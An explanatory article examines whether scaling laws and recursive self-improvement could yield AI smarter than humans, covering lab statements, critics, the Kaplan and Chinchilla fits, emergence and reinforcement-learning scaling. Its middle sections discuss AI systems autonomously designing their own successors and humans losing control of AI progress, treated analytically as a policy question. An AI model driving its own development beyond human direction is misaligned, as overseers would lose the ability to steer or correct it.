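# Scaling laws and the prospect of AI surpassing the smartest humans through recursive self-improvement

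## The argument from scaling to machines smarter than any human

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict how an AI model's error or test score changes as its builders add parameters, data or computing power. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these formulas to plan training. Several of them expect the same inputs to produce systems more capable than the best human experts. They also expect such systems to do a growing part of AI research, so that AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. This loop is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). People hope or fear that it will lead to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

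Written out in steps, the argument has five premises:

1. Capability rises predictably with computing power, data and better algorithms.
2. These inputs can keep growing.
3. The rise does not stop at the level of the best humans.
4. AI research is among the tasks that AI will master.
5. Each gain in AI then brings the next one sooner.

If the first three premises hold, machines will eventually become smarter than people, at a speed limited by chips, data and ideas. Premises 4 and 5 are about that speed. A person can accept either group of premises and reject the other, as several people in this debate do.

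### What training does and what computing power buys

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, which is a word or part of one. The program compares these probabilities with the piece that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that piece more probable. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. The model's average error in these predictions is called its loss. The model learns grammar and chemistry because they help lower the loss, without anyone programming them in. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls such systems "grown more than designed" and says that the results of large training runs sometimes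 surprise the people who start them.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, such as solving a maths problem or fixing a bug, usually many times, and a checker scores the attempts. Training then makes the text that led to high scores more likely. The technology critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that the variant behind much of the recent progress needs answers that a machine can mark right or wrong, which is why coding and mathematics have gained most. Pachocki, who works inside a laboratory, concedes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured skills faster than others. This directly affects Premise 4, because a machine can check whether a piece of training code runs faster than before but has a much harder time judging whether an experiment was worth running.

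All of this requires arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute, the total used to train one model, grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. More of it allows a bigger model trained on more text, and more attempts in reinforcement learning. After training, inference compute lets the model reason for longer or lets thousands of copies work at the same time. Researchers also use experimental compute to test ideas before committing to a full-scale training run.

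Each further improvement takes more compute. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball suggests that ten times the compute might raise a model's reliability from 90 to 99 per cent, and the next tenfold increase only from 99 to 99.9. His numbers are illustrative, not measured, but equal multiples of compute do yield smaller and smaller absolute gains. Improvements in algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability, work against this trend. Ball cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human researchers raise a single laboratory's efficiency about fourfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory that bought no new chips could train next year as if it had four times as many.

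The argument depends on how separate the two sources of progress are. Pachocki sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling, and he observes that algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. If he is right, a laboratory cannot simply make up for missing chips with more researchers, human or artificial, and premise 5 is much weaker wherever premise 2 fails.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine and Yudkowsky's term

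The second half of the argument is much older than language models. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines. In the passage that Salvaggio quotes, he wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

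The first step is true by definition, because a machine that is better than humans at everything is also better at designing machines. Good therefore needs no further argument for premise 4. His "unquestionably" applies to the second step, and it is too strong. A better designer also faces a harder problem, because the machine it has to improve on is better too. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine needs ten years to design its successor, and the successor needs twenty to design the next. Good's definition doesn't rule this out. Whether the generations come faster or slower depends on whether design skill grows faster than the difficulty of the problem, a condition that economists have since put into equations.

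Good's definition also leaves open how anybody would get the first such machine. The scaling argument fills that gap with premises 1 and 2.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, later popularised the term recursive self-improvement and the idea of a "seed AI", a starting system whose improvements to itself lead to all later ones. Unlike the machine that starts Good's explosion, which already surpasses every human at everything, a seed AI needs to be skilled at only one job, improving itself. By 2008, according to Der Spiegel (2026), AI researchers were using a sound effect, "foom", to describe what such a system would do.

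Companies today describe AI agents that write code and run experiments inside firms with thousands of employees, and the agents and employees together produce a new model. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. At present it is a company rather than a program rewriting itself.

### How the premises come apart

Premises 1 to 3 can hold without 4 and 5, depending on how premise 3 is read. If it means that AI surpasses people at every intellectual task, premise 4 follows by Good's reasoning. If it means that AI surpasses people in one field after another, AI research may be among the last. Models might outdo the best programmers, mathematicians and diagnosticians and still choose poorly among experiments that each tie up expensive chips for a week. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that more compute and data may be unable to supply the judgement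 that separates a great researcher from a competent one. In that case, the pace of AI progress would still depend on investment and human ideas.

Premise 5 could also be false even if the other premises are true. AI might be excellent at research and still be held back by a shortage of chips, or by new ideas getting harder to find.

The conclusion could still hold if any one of the premises failed. If chip production stalled, premise 2 would fail, but *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that abundant artificial labour could still speed up software progress considerably without a matching rise in compute for experiments, particularly through enhancements made after the main training run. Premise 3 would fail if no system ever beat the best human researcher. Even so, a merely competent artificial researcher could run in a hundred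 thousand copies, day and night, and that may be enough to speed up the field. If premise 1 failed because returns to scale flattened, automated researchers might still find a new architecture that existing formulas did not predict.

Anthropic makes a bolder claim about these partial cases. Even if its model Claude never acquires good research taste, Anthropic argues, a conservative reading of the evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", because each researcher would steer far more work than before. The second half of that sentence does not deliver the first. Anthropic itself invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing according to which the parts of a process that have not sped up cap the pace of the whole. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest goes no faster, the overall speed-up is

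1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose choosing directions takes up 5 per cent of the original work and stays at human speed. However fast the other 95 per cent becomes, the work as a whole can go at most twenty times faster. That would be an enormous change, but for progress to keep compounding beyond that, AI would have to take over part of the remaining 5 per cent as well. So research taste matters more to premise 5 than Anthropic's "conservative reading" implies.

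Its case for premise 4 is better. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture beneath all current frontier models, come years apart. Most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Much of that work has clear success criteria, which reinforcement learning needs.

### What the laboratories hold

Anthropic's leaders state the strongest version of premise 3. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" with 50 million members, each "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner". He thought such AI might be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. As evidence for premise 1, he notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

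Anthropic is more guarded about premises 4 and 5. In June it described three possible futures. In the first, which it thinks unlikely, the trend stalls. In the second, where it believes the evidence points, AI does most of the development work while people continue to set directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. By September Amodei (2026) had become more alarmed. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that the industry had to slow down.

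OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input than the intern. OpenAI says that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that it does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

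Pachocki, writing the same day, accepts nearly the whole argument. He holds that computing power drives progress and that machine intelligence is already starting to exceed human intelligence in some ways that matter. He has "a strong expectation" that the present speed could last into recursive self-improvement (RSI), based on internal results that he does not publish. OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he doubts that greatly accelerating the field is the right thing for researchers to do collectively.

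The other large companies have said less. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously*, the Associated Press reported Elon Musk's March 2026 claim that each of xAI's Grok models "is built by the one before it", with people less and less involved. He expected full automation by the end of 2026 or in 2027 at the latest. By contrast, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI wants a "humanist superintelligence" within set limits and without a high degree of autonomy, according to the same report. A personal newsletter, The Random Archivist's *2027*, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin second-hand as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Two researchers at Meta, though not the company itself, have argued for a different goal. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*,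 consider self-improvement dangerous and possibly slow to arrive in full, and would rather build AI that does research with people.

These statements are good evidence of what the companies are trying to do, but weaker evidence that it will work, since the people making them raise money on the prospect. Anthropic's amended filing for a stock market listing deserves a little more weight than a blog post, because a company is legally responsible for what it says in such a filing. In it, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. However, that legal responsibility also gives a company a reason to disclose anything that might conceivably happen.

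Critics dispute different premises of the argument. Salvaggio accepts that AI has improved at tasks a machine can grade, but denies that this shows progress in the other abilities a self-improving system would need. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that past attempts to have AI models train and improve new ones had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind and David Holtz of OpenAI, both speaking for themselves, were sceptical of the latest evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. Such objections concerned the rigour of the evidence and the even faster growth in the company's spending on compute.

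### Whether it has begun

Thickstun also says that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been under way for years, because researchers have used one generation of models to write code for the next. This is consistent with his other claims because the term has at least three meanings, and the companies switch between them. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who follows the industry, noticed that OpenAI's September post never spells out the abbreviation.

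Recursive self-improvement, in its loosest sense, only requires AI to take part in making better AI, and that began years ago. A stricter definition requires AI's contribution to make progress noticeably faster. The strictest, which Anthropic used in June, requires an AI system to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic wrote of that standard, "We are not there yet."

Three months later Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement (RSI) "is starting to happen" across the industry. In support he linked to Anthropic's June publication and Pachocki's essay, which both treat RSI as still to come. Amodei does report faster progress, but he has also moved from the strictest meaning of RSI to the middle one, so the change in wording does not by itself show that the industry crossed a threshold over the summer.

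Ball, who by November had joined OpenAI and was writing in a personal capacity, proposed clearer terms in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron, or railways carried the material for more railways. Strong recursion occurs when a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor autonomously, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. He applied these terms to a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. Ball suspected that people very often specified those tasks, so he considered the study good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion.

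His distinction is useful, but it sorts cases by who is in charge, while premise 5 is about speed, which can vary separately. An AI system could build its successor alone and take a decade to do it. People could also keep every important decision while their tools made each generation arrive sooner than the last, and Ball himself allows in his Hyperdimensional essay that weak recursion might bring faster progress than anything so far. Evidence that humans still set the tasks is therefore only weak evidence against acceleration, and acceleration would be only weak evidence that humans have lost control of AI progress.

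Lawmakers now also have to decide what "recursive self-improvement" means. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and the press reported a delay of 60 to 90 days. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* described a wait before companies could use powerful new models to develop more advanced successors. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24, drawing on Politico, described a period in which models could not improve their own abilities autonomously, in *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. A programmer who asked a new model to fix a bug in next year's training code would break the rule under the first description but not under the second.

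## Training experiments: how error falls with size, data and compute

The evidence for premise 1, that capability rises predictably with scale, begins with experiments on small models. Researchers train a series of models that differ in number of parameters or amount of training text, and measure each model's loss on text that was not used in training. They plot the losses against size, data or compute and fit a curve to the points. They then use the curve to forecast the loss of a model far larger than any in the series before it is trained.

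The curve is usually some form of power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. If both axes of the graph go up in multiples (1, 10, 100), a power law is a straight line, which is easy to extend. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the laws are influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, which lets researchers use models that need little compute in place of models that need much more.

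### Kaplan's case for bigger models

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and predicts. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is about 1.95 if that probability was one in seven, and 0 if it was 1.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, including Amodei, who guided the project.

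When data and computing power were plentiful, loss fell in proportion to *N*^−0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters, so doubling a model's size lowered its loss by about 5 per cent. When compute was allocated optimally, loss fell in proportion to *C*^−0.050, where *C* is the amount of compute, so ten times the compute cut loss by about 11 per cent. This trend held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. The network's shape had little effect by comparison. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

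The team also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between a bigger model and more text. Under their formulas, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's own GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and the Megatron-Turing model had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

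### Chinchilla and the case for more data

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were much too large for the amount of text they had seen. They trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best size for each compute budget in three ways. In one, they fixed nine budgets and trained models of different sizes at each. Small models lacked capacity and large ones got too little training, so the loss was lowest at a size in between. They also traced the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute, and they fitted a formula to all the final losses. All three methods gave roughly the same answer, that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a model should be about three times larger and trained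 on about three times as much text.

For Gopher's compute budget, this implied a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent. It also took less compute to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

This prediction went well beyond the range of the experiments, because Chinchilla's compute budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets. But the test compared only two large models, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge, so it showed that a model with 70 billion parameters beat one with 280 billion at that budget, not that 70 billion was the best size.

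Both teams had found that loss falls smoothly with compute, but they disagreed about how to divide that compute between model size and training data. The reason lies in details of the experiments. During training, a setting called the learning rate controls how far each step moves the parameters, and developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every model. A loss measured partway through a run therefore came from a model whose learning rate was still high, and it was higher than a run planned for that length would have achieved. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this had made short training look less effective than it was and had skewed the earlier advice towards larger models. They also noted that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that small models suggested a different trend from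 larger ones.

Later work explained the discrepancy differently. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues reproduced the older set-up closely enough to get nearly the same law. According to the summary of that study in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the discrepancy came from how the teams counted parameters, how long they took to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and whether they tuned their settings separately for each model size. These choices distort the results for small models most. An expert team had thus fitted a straight line through several orders of magnitude and drawn advice from it that was wrong by a factor of four at Gopher's scale.

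### The loss formula, with numbers

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has become the standard one:

*L* = *L*₀ + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

*L* is the predicted loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *L*₀ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The next word might be either "big" or "large", for example. The term *a*/*N*^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and *b*/*D*^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The constants *a*, *b*, α and β are fitted to experimental results, not derived from theory.

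Chinchilla's published constants are *L*₀ = 1.69, *a* = 406.4, *b* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 70 billion parameters (*N*) and 1.4 trillion tokens (*D*), the model-size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163. Adding these to *L*₀ gives a loss of about 1.94. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so if compute increases tenfold and is split evenly, *N* and *D* each grow by a factor of √10, about 3.16, and the loss falls to about 1.86. The table continues the calculation.

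| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 0.247 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.175 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.124 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.088 |

Each tenfold increase removes about 29 per cent of the error above the floor. That percentage barely changes from row to row, and the formula has no point at which improvement stops, which supports the claim that "scaling works". But the absolute gains shrink from 0.072 to 0.051 to 0.036, and each gain takes ten times the input of the one before, which supports the claim that "returns diminish". The two claims are compatible descriptions of the same curve, and neither settles much.

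Knowing the practical value of a small drop in loss would settle more, but the formula leaves it out. A thought experiment by Kaplan and colleagues shows that the total loss is a poor guide to this value. Suppose someone appended random tokens to every text. No model could predict them, so every model's loss would rise by the same constant. Real improvements would then be a smaller share of the total loss but worth just as much. The distance between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss is therefore the better measure. Even a small decrease in that distance might represent a large gain in ability, though it might not.

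### Refitting Chinchilla

The constants behind the table turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They had no access to the original data, so they recovered the losses of 245 training runs by reading the position and colour of each dot in a chart from the DeepMind paper. They set aside five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest.

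Their curve fit the data better and had noticeably different constants: a floor of 1.82, *a* = 482, *b* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original margins of error were also implausibly narrow. Margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the DeepMind team had probably done fewer than 500. One of its lead authors later confirmed that the problems arose because the team had averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best values. Rounding in the published paper made the problems worse.

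Chinchilla's training did not depend on this fit. The faulty constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team had trained Chinchilla with 20, in line with its other methods. The refit also gives about 20, which strengthens the practical advice to use that ratio. For runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, however, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the data were consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At exactly 10^26 FLOP, the best model could therefore have anywhere from 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

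With the new constants, the example starts at 1.97 and falls to 1.92, and the part above the floor shrinks by 34 per cent per tenfold increase instead of 29 per cent. The table is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast. The two sets of constants give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but scaling could still lower it by up to 0.25 under the published constants and 0.16 under the refit. How far pretraining can still reduce the loss depends on *L*₀, which no experiment measures directly.

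### What newer work says about pretraining laws

*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested an alternative kind of language model against standard ones. The standard models' loss still followed an approximate power law over the range of training budgets tested. Lourie and colleagues, who work at Meta and New York University, found the pattern in models of only 4 million parameters, a size at which others had called scaling laws unreliable. They found it by tuning hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible. With 64 it appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models are less sensitive to the choice of settings. The share of random settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 per cent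 at 134 million.

Developers now often deliberately exceed Chinchilla's ratio of twenty training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. But a company also pays each time somebody uses the model, so a smaller model trained on far more tokens can cost less overall. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites work by Gadre and colleagues in which scaling laws still predicted the loss of such overtrained models.

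The supply of text is a harder problem for the formula, because the classical laws assume that a model trains on fresh text and sees it only once. The last row of the table requires 44 trillion tokens, and a developer with fewer must reuse some text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the laws to this case by converting each token derived from existing data into an equivalent amount of fresh data. Under the new law, the bottleneck can be compute, data or model size, depending on the budget. The original curves can therefore be correct for fresh text seen once and still not describe what laboratories do when they reuse text.

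### Why a good fit can give a bad forecast

Curves that closely fit the same training runs can diverge when extended to larger ones. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this divergence using four published sets of training runs, including one from Meta's Llama 3. They fitted a curve to each set with the standard Chinchilla procedure, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves.

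Part of this spread came from poor fitting, because the standard procedure often stopped well short of the best match. But better fitting does not eliminate the spread. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei still found a 75-fold difference when they considered only curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit. People who use a loss curve to predict the date of a future model face the same uncertainty, but usually don't report it.

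The choice of formula also affects extrapolations. *Skaling* (2026) compared Chinchilla's formula with one that joins the size and data terms in a way closer to Kaplan's. On one large set of runs, both explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in loss, but Chinchilla's errors were about three times as large when the formulas were used to predict the loss of bigger models. The new formula's advantage nearly vanished at the most distant points tested.

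An error in the floor can reverse a decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two ways of arranging the layers of a Transformer, "pre-norm" and "post-norm". When they gave each design its own floor, the fitted curves predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond those they had tested, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they assumed a common floor. They could not determine from the small models which assumption was right, because the floor only becomes visible once the curve begins to flatten. They chose pre-norm, partly because it did better near the sizes they had tested, where the law is most trustworthy.

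With a deeper theory, researchers might know which curve to trust, but Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that they had no solid theoretical understanding of their laws, which made it hard to know when to rely on them. They did know that the laws would fail somewhere, because the predicted loss kept falling with compute and would eventually be lower than the slow growth in data they recommended could support. They put that point at around 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and Chinchilla's training run came close to it. By then DeepMind had changed the recommendation to growing data as fast as model size, which removes most of the contradiction. The predicted breakdown came from a mistaken recommendation rather than a limit of language models, which is a reason to be cautious both about claiming that scaling will hit a limit and about denying it.

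The laws are still useful for planning. A 300-fold jump is long, and Lourie and colleagues' well-tuned laws predicted losses accurately across one order of magnitude. A laboratory that scales up in steps can refit its curve after each step. Premise 1 is much safer as a claim about the next model than about the one five generations later.

### From loss to ability

These results concern how well a model predicts text, whereas premise 1 is about capability. The two are closely linked when models are trained on the same data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that such models have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even if their size or architecture differs. Lourie and colleagues build on this finding and saw the same pattern in their own models. On several simple question-answering tests, accuracy followed a single trend against loss for both arrangements of layers.

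The condition is strict, however. In *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), models trained with the same amount of compute on different mixtures of text got different scores on tests of common sense and reasoning. Laboratories often change their data. Even with the data fixed, the link only guarantees that two models with equal loss will be about equally able, so somebody still has to train a model to that loss to find out what it can do.

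This gap became known as "emergence". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If they are right, abilities can appear suddenly even while loss falls smoothly, and further scaling might bring abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

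In their 2023 reply, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with a probability of 50 per cent, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per digit it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If a test accepts only fully correct answers, scores stay near zero for a long while and then leap, even though accuracy per digit rises steadily.

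The reply explains how a leap can arise without any sudden change inside the model, and forecasters can use it by measuring accuracy on individual digits. The leap still matters, because a person who needs the sum needs all ten digits to be right, and long tasks such as writing a working program are also all-or-nothing. The reply also doesn't explain every case. According to Lourie and colleagues, later studies found that carefully chosen metrics remove some of the irregularity in task scores but not all of it.

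In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) gathered existing data on task scores and found that only 39 per cent of cases closely followed a linear trend, which would make prediction easy. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Some of the other 61 per cent may follow a curve of a different shape, but this helps forecasters little unless they know the shape in advance.

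Part of the trouble may be that loss is an average. Most tokens in a text are easy or irrelevant to any given skill, so the average can hide an improvement on the few that matter. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts task scores from the losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its predictions were on average 44 per cent better than those of the usual S-shaped curves. This suggests that some of the apparent unpredictability arises because averaging discards information, and that forecasts of ability can still improve a good deal. Tasks still respond differently to scale, with some improving steadily, some levelling off and a few getting worse.

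Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, tied on two and did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. A group of 73 competitive forecasters had expected the best model's average score to reach 63.4 per cent by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that mark more than a year early.

Broad averages are thus a better basis for premise 1 than any particular skill, but premise 4 concerns a particular skill, choosing good experiments. Kaplan and colleagues compared loss to the size of an economy, whose smooth growth doesn't show which technologies are producing it. Similarly, a pretraining curve doesn't show the loss at which a model begins to choose good experiments. It also doesn't show whether that skill comes from pretraining at all, rather than from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which these formulas leave out.

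## Training experiments: can models exceed the people they learn from?

Premise 3 is that capability keeps rising past the level of the best humans. One objection is that a language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, so a perfect model would write exactly as people do and no better. Its loss could then fall to the lowest possible value without the model becoming smarter than the people who wrote the text.

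The objection is mistaken because predicting a text can require more knowledge than writing it. A chemist who writes "the yield was 73 per cent" did not have to foresee that number, because she ran the reaction and measured it. A model has only the preceding text, so to give 73 a high probability it would have to know more about the reaction than she did beforehand. Text is full of facts that writers learned by observing the world, and training rewards a model for predicting them more accurately, even beyond what the writer could have predicted.

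So prediction isn't inherently limited to human ability, though this doesn't show that any model gets that far. A model may also have abilities that its output doesn't show. For example, a good predictor plays a beginner's move when it continues a beginner's chess game.

### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model trained only to imitate chess players can play better than all of them. They trained three models on human games from the chess site lichess.org, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

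The model that learned from players rated below 1000 and the one that learned from players rated below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The third model did not surpass the players it learned from.

The gain depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a model picks from its predictions. At temperature 1 it plays each move as often as it predicts a player would, and near 0 it almost always plays the likeliest move. Suppose that in some position every player finds the right move 60 per cent of the time and otherwise makes a mistake particular to that player. A model that copies these players faithfully also finds the right move 60 per cent of the time, but one that always picks the most common move finds it every time. The effect is like a vote in which the players' separate errors cancel out. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a model that exactly reproduces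 the mix of players cannot beat the best of them, because its average result is the average of theirs.

Voting doesn't help when the voters share a mistake. The team suspects this is why the third model failed, since the moves in its training games were less varied. Random mistakes may explain why a player rated 1000 is weaker than one rated 1500, but they don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000.

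The mathematics also applies to specialists. If each expert is strong in one field and guesses in the others, a model that learns from all of them can outperform each of them across all the fields combined. This matters more for language models than the chess result does, because no person has read the literature of every science. Within each field, however, such a model only matches its specialist. Zhang and colleagues say the effect is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond those of human experts. The chess result is also limited, since a rating of 1500 is far below a master's.

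DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess in a different way, by playing against itself without using any human games, and became far stronger than the masters. Zhang and colleagues describe it as far surpassing earlier champion programs such as Stockfish. The rules of chess determine the result of every game, so AlphaZero got accurate feedback however strange its moves were.

### How a checker trains a language model

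Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies this kind of verdict to language models. A program gives the model a problem, and the model writes, say, 16 solutions. A checker compares each final answer with the known answer, or runs the code against a set of tests, and awards 1 or 0. The program then subtracts the group's average from each score. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right one gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

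Nobody shows the model a good solution, so it can find one that no human has written, and training will reinforce it. But if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average, which leaves the model no differences to learn from. A language model may fail every attempt at a very hard theorem, whereas AlphaZero always had an opponent of its own strength.

### The S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this kind of training. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours, an hour's work by one chip being one GPU-hour, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics. They measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from training and fitted this curve:

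*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

*R* is the pass rate after an amount of compute *C*, *R*₀ is the rate at the start and *A* is the ceiling. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. With *B* at 2, close to the value for their best recipe, a run has made 80 per cent of its total gain at twice *M* and 94 per cent at four times *M*. More compute after that can add only the remaining 6 per cent.

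This ceiling is specific to the model, the set of problems and the training recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches of problems and allowing longer reasoning also raised it, and a larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Other choices, such as how to normalise the scores, mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. A laboratory that hits a plateau can therefore look for a better recipe, which is one way research labour can substitute for compute.

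Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and correctly forecast the next 50,000. The forecast covered only a doubling of compute, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, relaxed the second condition. They fitted curves to two runs of a 14-billion-parameter model, then nearly doubled the compute and checked the forecasts, including on other kinds of task. Forecasts for mathematics held up, while those for coding and planning were less reliable. They also tried a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling, and it fitted the early data almost as well as the S-shaped curve. Later, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. As with pretraining, early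 results are not enough to predict where performance will end up.

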